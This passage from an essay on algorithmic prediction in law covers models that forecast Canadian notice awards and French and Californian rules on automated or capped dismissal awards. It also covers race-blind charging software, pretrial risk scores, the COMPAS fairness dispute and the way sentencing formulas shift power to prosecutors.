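The researchers then tried methods that can find patterns a simple formula would miss. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question in theirs was whether the worker had served less than twelve years, and further questions led to a prediction of 4.32 months for a poorly qualified worker with one year's service. They also used a random forest, which averaged the predictions of a thousand such trees.

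| Model | Half of predictions within (months) | The same error at $5,000 a month | Three-quarters of predictions within (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of service, straight line | 2.36 | $11,800 | 4.00 |
| Length of service and character of job | 2.10 | $10,500 | 3.81 |
| All recorded factors, regression | 2.05 | $10,250 | 3.59 |
| Decision tree | 1.89 | $9,450 | 3.90 |
| Random forest | 1.93 | $9,650 | 3.55 |

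The tree improved on the regression by about five days in the typical case but did worse on the harder ones. A neural network, a more flexible model with many adjustable weights, was far worse, with an average error of 5.9 months, because there were too few cases to train it. One rule of thumb calls for fifty examples per weight, so about 1,500 rulings would support only thirty weights. The best network tested needed nearly three hundred, and it fitted the rulings used to train it but predicted new ones poorly.

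More rulings would help the network, but they would not change the fact that judges gave very different awards to workers who looked alike in the data. Well-qualified operational workers with less than five years' service received between one and eighteen months. Among operational workers in their forties with the same qualification score and similar service, awards typically differed from the group's median by 2.43 months. Any model, however complex, has to make the same prediction for two workers if it receives identical facts about them.

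How much of that variation can be predicted depends on what the analysts recorded about each case. In *Using Machine Learning to Predict Reasonable Notice Awards*, Anthony Niblett found that boosted decision trees, which add trees one after another to correct earlier errors, reduced prediction error by up to 15 per cent compared with a linear model. Neural networks didn't improve his predictions. In *The Gap Between Deep Learning and Law*, Lam, Dahan and colleagues (2020) gave RoBERTa, an early language model, written summaries of the cases instead of coded features. Its predictions were 69 per cent accurate within a margin of two either way, presumably months. That looks better than the regression, though the two studies used different data. RoBERTa is tiny by 2026 standards, so its score is a poor guide to what a current system could do with a whole case file.

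Companies claim much greater accuracy. Niblett co-founded Blue J Legal, which developed software for predicting notice, and he discloses this in his academic work. Blue J Legal's *Blue J L&E Accurately Predicts Reasonable Notice* advertises predictions within 8 per cent of the actual award on average. On a ten-month award, that would be an error of less than a month, well under half the typical error in the table. The company illustrates its claim with ten recent rulings, nine of which fell inside its predicted range, but ten cases that it selected itself are weak evidence. Dahan and colleagues thought it would be surprising if any program could predict exact awards while judges remained free to respond to particular facts.

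### The awards that the formula missed

Dahan and colleagues picked out 123 rulings in which the award differed from the prediction by four months or more, and read them all.

In *Johnson v. James Western Star*, a salesman received twenty-four months' notice after only four years' service, when the straight-line formula would have given him about seven. He had left a senior position after twenty-one years with another company because his new employer promised him promotion, but the new employer dismissed him before promoting him. In *Galant v. Shomrai Hadath*, an 88-year-old ritual slaughterer with thirty years' service received two months, when the formula would have given him about twenty. He had already said he meant to retire soon, and the judge also took into account that the organisation's proprietor was a volunteer.

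The researchers report that the judge explained the exceptional circumstances in all 123 cases. They concluded that the inconsistency was tolerable and that the law balanced predictability and flexibility well.

This supports the claim that judges notice what a fixed formula leaves out, but the support would be stronger if the researchers had also read a sample of rulings that the model predicted well. If many other workers had also left secure jobs because of a promise and received ordinary awards, the exceptions would look more like luck. A judge who makes an unusual award will nearly always write down a reason for it, and Cox's argument about judicial reasons gives some reason to doubt that the written reason always determined the award. The number of exceptions is also uncertain. The 123 cases are about 9 per cent of the total, which is hard to reconcile with a test in which a quarter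 of predictions were wrong by more than 3.59 months.

Some of the facts behind unusual awards are also common enough to measure. In a larger dataset, Niblett found that workers whom the employer had induced to join received 1.14 months more on average. A designer could add that to the formula, but it would still have left the salesman in *Johnson* more than a year short of what the judge thought fair.

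### Women's awards

An outcome predictor reproduces past judges' prejudices, so any bias against women in Canadian courts would carry over into its predictions. Niblett describes a study by Kenneth Thornicroft of 132 appeal decisions from 2000 to 2011. After Thornicroft allowed for other relevant factors, the 27 women received about one and a half months less notice than the 105 men.

Niblett, in *Algorithms as Legal Decisions* (2020), tested this on 1,728 decisions by judges and arbitrators from 1997 to 2019, using data that Blue J's staff had helped to compile. The plain averages showed a similar gap, with women receiving 1.46 months less. But the women had served for less time, were younger and earned less. Once Niblett held these and other factors constant, his estimates ranged from 0.165 months in women's favour to 0.027 months against them, and none was statistically distinguishable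 from zero. (His text gives the last figure as 0.28, or about a week, but the smaller number in his table fits his conclusion better.) The margins of error are narrow enough to rule out a direct gap close to a month and a half across the whole dataset.

Niblett largely reproduced Thornicroft's result when he looked only at appeals from the same years. When he applied Thornicroft's method to all 871 decisions from that period, he found no gap. So Thornicroft seems to have found a real pattern in a small group of appeals that doesn't hold for the courts in general. With only 27 women, a few unusual cases could have produced the gap.

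Women can still receive less because of factors the law allows judges to consider, such as occupation. Of the 127 clerical workers in Niblett's data, 110 were women. In his best-fitting model, clerical workers received about three-quarters of a month less than the baseline group of workers in unlisted occupations, while upper managers received one and a half months more. A secretary would therefore receive over two months less than a senior manager of the same age, length of service and pay.

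Pay affects the award in two ways. The men in the data earned an average of $102,292 a year and the women $62,521, in 2010 dollars. Niblett estimates that a pay difference of that size is associated with roughly half a month's extra notice. The court then multiplies the months of notice by the worker's salary, so the lower-paid worker gets fewer months and less money for each month.

Leaving gender out of the model would do nothing about this, because job title and salary carry much of the same information. Whether it counts as bias is partly a moral question. A defender of the present law could say that senior managers need longer to find comparable work, which, if true, would justify the difference. But the model would return the same weights even if that assumption were wrong.

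### When predictions become rulings

Niblett imagines a middle manager called Sam who is fired after twelve years. The firm offers four months, Sam wants eighteen, and an outcome predictor estimates twelve. If judges simply adopted such predictions, the result would no longer depend on which judge heard the case. If both sides knew the figure in advance, they would have little reason to go to court. However, the predictions would still contain any mistake that most judges shared.

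The problem arises when the model is next updated, because the database now includes Sam's twelve months as a ruling. It looks like evidence of what a judge thought reasonable, although no judge assessed the case independently. Suppose the database holds 1,000 human rulings with an average of ten months, and finding work then becomes harder, so that judges deciding for themselves would award twelve. If the next year's 100 awards all follow the model's prediction, the average stays at ten, and it will stay there every year that this continues. If judges decide half of the new cases independently, the average rises to only about 10.1 after a year. Even if they decided every new case independently, it would reach only about 10.2, because the old rulings outnumber the new ones, but it would keep rising in later years.

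Copying also makes the model look more accurate than it is. Its measured error falls as more of the rulings in the test set are copies of its own earlier predictions. A court could see the typical error drop from two months to one and conclude that the software had improved. To avoid this, the court would have to record which awards followed a prediction and have judges decide some cases without seeing one.

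In *Wallace v. United Grain Growers* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed longer notice where an employer had behaved badly in dismissing someone. Dahan and colleagues found that these extensions usually added one to four months. In *Honda Canada v. Keays* (2008), the court ended the practice and told judges to treat the worker's distress as a separate claim. A model would have needed years of rulings to learn the 1997 change, and one trained in 2007 would have kept adding the extra months after the 2008 ruling. Higher courts could still correct a model through new rulings, but only if somebody brought a case, and fewer people would do so once both sides expected the predicted figure.

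A future court might want to reconsider the heavy weight given to length of service. The Canadian mediator Barry Fisher, whom Dahan and colleagues cite, objects that this weighting assumes everyone has had the same chance to stay with one employer. Older immigrants, people with disabilities and people who have had to relocate often have not. Judges who rely on a formula dominated by years of service would make that weight harder to question.

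Niblett suggests a different kind of model that could avoid copying past judges. It would use records of perhaps millions of dismissed workers to predict how long people like Sam actually take to find a similar job. Today's awards would still influence the data, because people with more notice can search for longer. Using the model also requires agreement that the purpose of notice is to cover the search for work. If judges disagree about that, as Cox's designers did, Niblett thinks this may be a reason to keep the law flexible.

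### France's fixed scale

Since September 2017, France's labour code has limited judges' discretion over awards for dismissal without a real and serious reason. It sets a minimum and a maximum, in months of gross pay, that depend on the worker's years of service. The maximum rises to twenty months at twenty-nine years. After eighteen years in a firm with at least eleven employees, a worker can receive from three to fourteen and a half months' pay. The judge may consider the worker's age and prospects, but only within that range. The limits don't apply if the dismissal was void, for example because of discrimination or harassment.

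The French and Canadian figures measure different things. A Canadian employer owes reasonable notice even when it was entitled to end the job, while the French award compensates for a dismissal without a good reason and is separate from notice pay. Still, the French scale shows what happens when a legislature fixes the weight of one factor and lets judges use the others only for small adjustments.

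In December 2018 the employment tribunal in Troyes refused to apply the French scale that caps awards for unfair dismissal, because international treaties entitle unfairly dismissed workers to adequate compensation. Several other tribunals did the same. France's highest court for such cases, the Court of Cassation, upheld the scale in May 2022. It also held that judges may not exceed the maximum in an individual case, even if the worker's loss is larger, because that would make awards uncertain and threaten equality before the law. That year the European Committee of Social Rights, whose decisions do not bind French courts, found the caps incompatible with the European Social Charter.

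The Court of Cassation thus rejected, in this field, the idea that justice requires someone with the power to depart from a rule when it produces an unjust result. In France, a worker in the position of the salesman in *Johnson* could receive at most five months' pay after four years' service, whatever his employer had promised him.

In 2017 the French appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tested Predictice, commercial software that predicts case outcomes, and concluded that it added little to the tools they already had. One criticism was that it confused words that merely appeared in a ruling with the facts that had decided the case. The trial predates modern language models, which handle text far better, so it is weak evidence of what such software could do now.

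### Firings that software decided

In all of these disputes a person had decided to dismiss the worker, and the court had to decide how much the employer should pay. Other workers have sued because software made or strongly shaped the decision to dismiss them. Teachers in Houston challenged a private company's secret formula that scored them on their pupils' test results, because they could lose their jobs over low scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their due-process claim to go to trial because they had no real way to check whether the scores were right. The school district settled and agreed not to end teachers' employment over scores the teachers couldn't verify.

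In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that this review had been little more than symbolic in several cases, so European limits on fully automated decisions applied.

California has now legislated on the same problem. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, calling its restrictions "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower one, the No Robo Bosses Act. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

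The Act forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if the reviewer can't confirm it or finds it misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the software and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a description of her data that the system used. This is one of several rights to an explanation that legislatures have created.

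National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the statute does not define "primarily", and much will depend on that word. An employer could claim that a low productivity score was only one of several considerations. The Act partly guards against this by reversing the burden of proof. In an enforcement case, once someone shows that the employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules. The corroboration requirement looks weaker, because the reviewer may use the same data that went into the software. If a warehouse scanner failed to record half of a worker's parcels, a manager who checks the score against the scanner's log will confirm the mistake.

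The law also leaves out many of the people most exposed to automated dismissal. The vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", the usual term for closing a driver's account. A driver who is lawfully classified as a contractor would therefore probably get no protection.

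Earlier drafts of the No Robo Bosses Act let workers sue for damages, but legislators removed that provision as well. The Act creates no private right of action, and the state's labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce it, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than half a week's pay for someone earning $60,000 a year, although officials who go to court can also seek punitive damages.

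## Prosecutions, from the charging decision to the sentence

A criminal case passes through several decisions by different officials, and each decision limits the next. Suppose a 24-year-old man in California takes a $600 phone from a shop and shoves the guard who tries to stop him at the door. A prosecutor decides whether to charge him and with what. The shove can turn the theft into robbery. Petty theft carries at most six months in a county jail, while this kind of robbery carries two, three or five years in prison. A judge decides whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. The prosecutor may then offer him a lesser charge in return for a guilty plea. If he is convicted, a judge sentences him.

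### The power not to charge

The prosecutor can also decline the case. She may think the evidence is thin, or that the suspect needs treatment more than a conviction, and in most American jurisdictions nobody can make her file charges. The Computational Policy Lab, the research group behind the best-known charging software, describes this discretion as "nearly absolute" in *Blind charging*. A declined case produces no trial and usually no published reasons, so outsiders can't easily see whether an office declines cases fairly.

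Courts rarely help defendants who allege racial bias in prosecution. According to *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021), the US Supreme Court last found in 1886 that officials had enforced a criminal law in breach of the Equal Protection Clause. Under the court's 1996 decision in *United States v. Armstrong*, a Black defendant who wants to search the prosecutor's files for bias must first show that the office did not prosecute similar suspects of other races, but most of the evidence for that is in those files.

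### Taking race out of the police report

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built a program that removes signs of race from a police report before the prosecutor reads it. If the report describes a Black man in a black jacket, she sees a placeholder for his race but still sees the jacket's colour. The program also replaces addresses, neighbourhoods, and hair and eye colour. It replaces names with labels such as "Victim 1", so she can still follow who did what to whom. Unlike a risk score, the program makes no prediction and recommends no decision.

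In the first pilot, in San Francisco in 2019 and 2020, prosecutors reviewed each selected case twice. They read the redacted report and recorded a provisional decision. A day or two later they read the full file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. A prosecutor who changed her mind had to explain why in writing.

To test the redaction, a member of the research team read redacted reports and guessed whether a Black suspect was involved. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a reader ranks a random case with a Black suspect above a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect knowledge gives 1. The reader scored 0.65 on single reports and 0.70 on pairs. A model that had only the alleged offence scored 0.63, so the redacted text helped the reader little. However, a model trained on the redacted reports scored 0.75, compared with 0.92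 for a model with the full file, and an experienced prosecutor might also notice cues that the reader missed.

The effect on charging is much less certain. Prosecutors completed just over 400 blind reviews and eventually charged 57 per cent of those suspects, compared with 52 per cent in cases without a blind review. For Hispanic suspects the figures were 68 and 51 per cent, the opposite of what supporters of blinding would hope for. Neither difference was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the offence, the suspect's record and the prosecutor. Supervisors could reassign cases and lawyers could skip the blind review, so the comparison was not fully random. Blinding also had little to correct, because the office had shown little sign of racial bias in charging before the pilot.

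After reading the full file, prosecutors reversed 95 provisional decisions to charge and 49 provisional decisions to dismiss, over a third of the total. New evidence presumably explains most of these reversals, but race could have influenced some, and the only safeguard against that was the written explanation.

Axios' *A program to mask suspects' race for better charging decisions* (2019) reported that the team was also working on software to predict, from the office's past decisions, which cases it was likely to drop, and to flag them. The published pilot tested only the redaction.

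### California's mandate

California has required prosecutors to use two-stage review since 1 January 2025. Under the California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024), an office must remove any stated race or ethnicity, all names, and descriptions of skin colour for the first review. The same prosecutor carries out both reviews, and she may consider any evidence in the second. If she changes her decision on whether to charge, the office must record the reason and disclose it on request once the case is over. She can choose the reason from a menu, with options such as a video that revealed a legal defence. An office may exclude whole classes of crime if it keeps a list of them with its reasons, according to the department's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors*.

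California provided no dedicated funding for race-blind charging. San Francisco's district attorney said in 2025 that her office needed about $1.4 million more before it could start (Poggio 2025, *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*). Offices using the Computational Policy Lab's software said that blind review added about 20 per cent to the time they spent on a case.

The lab's current program, bc2, uses the language model GPT-4.1 to find the narrative in a police report and redact it. Its developers, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), found in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* that 29 of California's 58 counties reported using it, and that offices ran at least 119,030 cases through it in 2025. Another 17 counties used something else, five said they were not complying, and seven did not reply.

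Walia and colleagues tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports and found that it left a name, a race or a description of skin colour or similar features in 3.3 per cent of them. A second language model searched for the leaks, and the team corrected the model's count using a sample that people had checked. They acknowledge that the real rate may be higher, because they had also used these reports to find and fix errors. Prosecutors' offices flagged incomplete redaction in only 0.7 per cent of reports. The team's test was strict, but busy prosecutors may also fail to report leaks.

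A perfectly redacted report can still reveal a lot about a suspect's race. The researchers used a language model to pick out possible racial cues in 1,445 reports, then estimated how well someone could tell white from non-white suspects within a county. The AUC was 0.82 with every cue. It fell to 0.70 without what California's rules remove, and to 0.63 without the locations and further physical details that bc2 also removes. Basic facts such as the alleged offence gave 0.53. By that measure, the state's rules remove only about two-fifths of the avoidable signal, and bc2 removes about two-thirds. These are estimates of what software can infer from a report, and a prosecutor who knows her county might do better or worse.

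Researchers do not yet know whether blind review changes who gets charged. In *Blind Justice* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko registered a randomised trial with about 49,000 planned cases at five sites. They needed so many because the effect may be small. If prosecutors charged Black and Hispanic suspects 2.75 percentage points more often than others, and blinding removed nine-tenths of that gap, even a trial of this size would detect the change only about 81 per cent of the time. The San Francisco pilot, with some 400 blind reviews, had very little chance of detecting it. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they had recently concluded a randomised trial, but gave no results.

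### The choice of charge

In California's blind stage, prosecutors decide only whether to charge. Any prosecutor would probably charge the man in the stolen phone case. She then chooses between theft and robbery with his name and photograph in front of her, and that choice could mean years in prison.

Yolo County adopted blind charging in 2021. Its district attorney, Jeff Reisig, told Poggio that a study of the county's data had found no statistically significant difference in charging by race. In July 2026, however, a judge there found that the office had charged Black murder defendants with "special circumstances", which expose a defendant to life without parole or death, more often than similar defendants of other races. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judge Finds Pattern of Racial Disparity in Yolo DA Charging Decisions* (2026), the office made these allegations against six of 13 Black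 defendants, 14 of 30 Hispanic defendants and five of 19 white defendants between 2012 and 2024. The numbers are small, and the three groups add up to 62 defendants, although the same report gives a total of 57. California's Racial Justice Act did not require the judge to find intentional discrimination.

The judge's finding and Reisig's can both be true, because most of the murder cases predate blind charging, and blind review would not have covered the choice of special circumstances anyway.

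Some critics think fixing the charging stage is too late. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases reaching prosecutors still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods. In *Contagious Discrimination*, Lu and Mungan (2026) develop a theory of how bias in policing, charging and sentencing can interact even when the courtroom's rules are race-blind. If police stop Black shoppers more often, a prosecutor who treats every file identically will still charge more Black shoppers. The evidence of bias in charging itself is mixed. In *Race and Class*, Robertson gave 467 American prosecutors invented cases that varied the defendant's race and class, and neither had a detectable effect on their decisions.

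### The "AI prosecutor" in Pudong

Researchers in Shanghai's Pudong district reported that their program could choose a criminal charge from a written description of a case with more than 97 per cent accuracy, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists develop AI ‘prosecutor’ that can press its own charges* (2021). They trained it on more than 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020. The program turned each description into 1,000 features, most of them too small or abstract to mean anything to a person, and chose among Shanghai's eight most common crimes. These included theft, dangerous driving and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a catch-all charge that the authorities often use to stifle dissent.

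The article doesn't explain how the team measured accuracy, but they probably counted how often the program chose the same charge as the human prosecutors. Matching the prosecutors' choices is easy in many cases, since a description of drunk driving looks nothing like a description of credit card fraud. It is also a poor measure of judgment, because a program that copied every political prosecution for "picking quarrels" would get a perfect score for that offence. And if prosecutors had brought charges in all the training cases, the program could not have learned when not to charge anyone.

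The program also relied on other people's accounts of the facts. The British Post Office prosecuted branch managers based on figures from a faulty accounting system, and a program that read the case files would probably have recommended charges too.

Later coverage went further. Science and Technology Daily (2022) reported that the system could judge whether a person is guilty with more than 97 per cent accuracy, which is a different and much harder task. The researchers had also announced plans to upgrade the program so that it could recognise rarer crimes and bring several charges against one suspect. A prosecutor in Guangzhou asked the South China Morning Post whether "the prosecutor, the machine or the designer of the algorithm" would take responsibility for a mistake.

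Later official plans are more modest. A Shanghai tender for a 2026 upgrade to the prosecutors' language model, *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*, refers to systems that assist with casework. It cites a 2025 national pilot plan from China's highest prosecution office.

### Building a risk score

Once the prosecutor files charges, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. More than 60 American jurisdictions use some form of pretrial risk assessment, according to a Bail Project count cited in ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm*.

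To build a risk score, researchers start with people whom judges released in the past. They record what the court knew at the time and what each person did next. They then look for a formula that links the two. Suppose they want to predict missed hearings from only two facts, and logistic regression gives:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.2 + 0.7 × (pending charge) + 0.9 × (earlier missed hearing)

Here p is the chance of missing court, and each bracket is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it isn't. If neither fact is true, the defendant has about a 10 per cent chance of missing court. A pending charge alone raises this to 18 per cent, and both facts raise it to 35 per cent.

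The PSA's designers seem to have rounded to get whole-number points, which loses some of this detail. A pending charge multiplies the odds of missing court by about 2.0, and an earlier missed hearing by about 2.5. If the researchers round both down to 2 points, the two facts count equally, although missed hearings mattered more in the data. The researchers then test the score on cases they had set aside.

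A court knows when someone misses a hearing, but nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so researchers usually predict rearrest. Suppose that 40 per cent of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest three-quarters of those who reoffend, while in the second they arrest half. The rearrest rates are then 30 and 20 per cent. A model could predict these rates perfectly and still be wrong about crime, because defendants in both neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate. Rearrest figures also include innocent people, and they count a minor drug arrest the same as an arrest for a shooting unless researchers separate the offences.

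The missing outcomes of jailed defendants, which reduced the PSA's usable data, can also bias a score. Suppose a judge sees 100 young men with the same record. She jails 40 who seem especially risky and releases 60, and police rearrest 12 of those released. The recorded rearrest rate is 20 per cent. If half of the jailed men would also have been rearrested, the rate for all 100 would have been 32 per cent. A program that learned only from the released men would underestimate the danger of releasing all 100.

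### Simulated bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used records of about 750,000 defendants who came before New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict missed hearings. They then simulated what would have happened if the model had decided whom to jail.

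| Who decides | Jailed, per 1,000 defendants | Missed court, per 1,000 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Model, jailing as many people as the judges | 264 | 85 |
| Model, allowing as many missed hearings as the judges | 153 | 113 |

The model could have cut missed hearings by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed hearings. Much of the gain came from the riskiest defendants. Judges released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

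These figures assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. If judges jailed people for good reasons that the records omit, the real gains would be smaller. To check this, the researchers compared lenient and strict judges, to whom the court assigns similar cases. They had the model choose additional defendants to jail from among the people lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe, until it matched the jailing rate of stricter judges. The model still did better than the stricter judges. The check avoids guessing what jailed people would have done, but it assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at spotting risks that the records omit.

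The simulation also gives the model the final decision, whereas real judges often override risk scores. It counts a release as a mistake even if the judge had another reason for it, such as keeping a single father with his children. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan used New York records to look for errors that differences in judges' aims could not explain. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk, but his method didn't establish such mistakes for the rest. New York has also changed its bail law since these defendants appeared in court, so the size of the gains is now mainly of historical interest.

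### Why COMPAS could look fair and unfair

The best-known dispute over risk scores began in 2016, when Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. They studied COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had labelled about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label meant much the same for both groups, because about six in ten of those labelled higher risk in each group were rearrested.

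Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed how both sides could be right. Any tool that labels people as high or low risk obeys this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that police rearrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk whom police rearrest.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had labelled low risk.
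- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people without a rearrest whom the tool had labelled high risk.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for two groups, but the base rate is 50 per cent in the first and 30 per cent in the second. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40 per cent, for the first group and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17 per cent, for the second.

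| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rearrested and labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Not rearrested but labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested in total | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

In both groups, 60 per cent of the people labelled high risk are rearrested. But the first group has more people wrongly labelled high risk and fewer people who are not rearrested overall, so a person who is not rearrested is more than twice as likely to have been labelled high risk in the first group as in the second.

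Officials could equalise the false-positive rates by raising the second group's rate to 40 per cent. If the tool still caught the same 180 people, it would also wrongly label 280 others as high-risk. Only 39 per cent of that group's high-risk labels would then be correct, so a judge could no longer treat the label as meaning the same thing for everyone.

A more accurate tool would narrow the gap. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false-positive rates would be 10 per cent and about 4 per cent. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives. The equation also applies to human judges who sort defendants into high and low risk, although their errors are harder to count because they don't usually write down a label.

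The equation doesn't determine which measure of fairness to use. A man jailed needlessly has good reason to care about the false-positive rate, while a judge reading a score needs to know how often it is right. The base rates may also be misleading. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, part of the difference in p comes from policing, and a tool can satisfy Northpointe's test by predicting that difference accurately.

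### Plea offers and the sentencing table

If the judge keeps the man with the stolen phone in jail, the prosecutor has more leverage in plea bargaining. She might offer to drop the robbery charge if he pleads guilty to theft and accepts the weeks he has already served as his sentence, and he could go home that day. If he insists that the shove was an accident, he may wait months for a trial and then face up to five years in prison. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang (2018) studied defendants in Philadelphia and Miami and found that pretrial release reduced the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer people pleaded guilty. A faulty risk score that keeps a defendant in jail could therefore also contribute to his conviction.

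About 95 per cent of American criminal cases end in plea bargains with virtually no judicial oversight, according to *For Fairer Courts, Address Prosecutor Bias*, a New Republic opinion piece by supporters of blind charging. A judge has to approve the plea, but usually sees only the final bargain and may never learn what else the prosecutor offered or threatened.

The federal sentencing guidelines show how a formula can strengthen the prosecutor's position. A commission wrote them under the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, basing them on a table with 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. The judge works out the offence level and the defendant's category, then finds the sentencing range in months in the table. Until *United States v. Booker* in 2005, judges had to sentence within that range except in unusual cases.

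Consider a man with no earlier convictions who shows a gun while robbing a bank. Under the rules in force at the time of *Booker*, and with no other adjustments, the prosecutor's choices would have produced these results:

| What the prosecutor does | Guideline range for the robbery | Mandatory extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges robbery only | 70–87 months | None | 70–87 months |
| Adds a separate charge for showing the gun | 41–51 months | 84 months | 125–135 months |
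| Charges robbery only and obtains a prompt guilty plea | 51–63 months | None | 51–63 months |

The man did the same thing in each row. If the prosecutor threatens to add the gun charge, the man risks more than ten years at trial, compared with about five if he pleads guilty. After *Booker*, the judge can go below the guideline range for the robbery, but she can't reduce the 84 months for the gun because Congress set that minimum by statute.

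The commission had foreseen part of this problem. It told judges to count a defendant's actual conduct even where the prosecutor had not charged it, so the range in the first row already includes extra time for the gun. But the commission could not stop prosecutors from using the mandatory penalties Congress had created.

### Did discretion move to prosecutors?

Many critics of the guidelines argued that discretion taken from judges would move to prosecutors. Blass writes in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* that the 1984 Act unexpectedly led most criminal defendants to take plea deals. This overstates the change, since guilty pleas already accounted for more than four in five federal convictions in the early 1980s. The share rose to about 97 per cent by 2012, but Congress had also passed mandatory minimum sentences in 1986, which gave defendants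 a strong reason to plead guilty regardless of the guidelines.

Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi followed 36,659 people through the federal system from arrest to sentence. According to a summary by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, Starr and Rehavi found that the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants came mainly from differences in prosecutors' initial charges, especially charges with mandatory minimums. This shows how much the choice of charge matters, but not whether it mattered less before the sentencing guidelines.

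Cody Tuttle's *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (2019) examined what happened after Congress raised the amount of crack cocaine that triggers a ten-year minimum sentence from 50 grams to 280 in 2010. Cases began to cluster just above 280 grams, particularly those of Black and Hispanic defendants. Tuttle concluded that prosecutors' discretion was responsible. The law made the sentence depend on weight, and some prosecutors apparently used their influence over the recorded weight to get the result they wanted.

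The evidence is mixed. When Terance Miethe (1987) compared prosecutions in Minnesota before and after the state adopted sentencing guidelines, he found little sign that discretion had shifted to charging and plea bargaining. *Booker* provides a partial test of the opposite change, because it made the federal guidelines advisory. If the guidelines had been the main source of prosecutors' power, this should have weakened it. Judges began to differ more in their sentencing, but guilty pleas still accounted for more than 95 per cent of federal convictions. Mandatory minimums, which *Booker* left in place, probably explain much of why pleas remained so common.

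The critics were therefore right that a sentencing formula can strengthen prosecutors. Whether it does depends on how much the sentence changes with a fact the prosecutor controls, and on whether anyone can review her choice.

### When software sets the range

Suppose a state replaced its sentencing table with a program, and judges had to follow its range unless they gave reasons for departing from it. If the range depended mainly on the charge, the prosecutor would gain the most. She could enter robbery, then theft, and see the exact range for each before making a plea offer. A defence lawyer with the same program could judge whether the offer was reasonable, but one without it would have to rely on the prosecutor's estimate.

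The state could base the program on the defendant's conduct, as the federal commission tried to do. Then the police officer who wrote the report would gain influence, because the sentence might depend on whether he wrote that the man shoved the guard or brushed past him. A language model that read the whole file could also consider the guard's statement and the video. But a prosecutor who could run it as often as she liked might learn which wording of the facts produced the longest sentence.

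Whoever sets an algorithm's weights would have power over every case in which it is used. The U.S. Sentencing Commission publishes amendments to its guidelines, and Congress can reject them before they take effect. A private company might keep its weights secret, as the owner of the risk-assessment tool COMPAS did in *State v. Loomis*, where the sentencing judge considered a COMPAS score.

Blass points out that the designers of the federal reform concentrated on judges and failed to consider how prosecutors and defendants would respond to more certain sentences. A trial of sentencing software could repeat that mistake if it measured only whether similar convictions led to similar sentences. Two men who did the same thing might plead guilty to different offences, and the results would still look consistent. To detect this, researchers would need the original police reports, the charges the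 prosecutor threatened and the plea offers she made. California's race-blind charging records would not be enough, because prosecutors have to explain switching between charging and not charging, but not choosing robbery over theft.

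## Zoning appeals and automated plan checks

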